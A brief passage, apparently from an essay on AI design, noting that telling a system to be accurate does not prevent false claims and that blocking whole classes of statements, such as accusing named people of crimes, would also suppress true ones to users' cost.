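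Instructing the system to be accurate doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since it still made some false claims. A developer could also block whole classes of statements that are hard to take back, such as accusing a named person of a crime. The system would then withhold true accusations too, which would harm users who rely on it to find out whom to trust.
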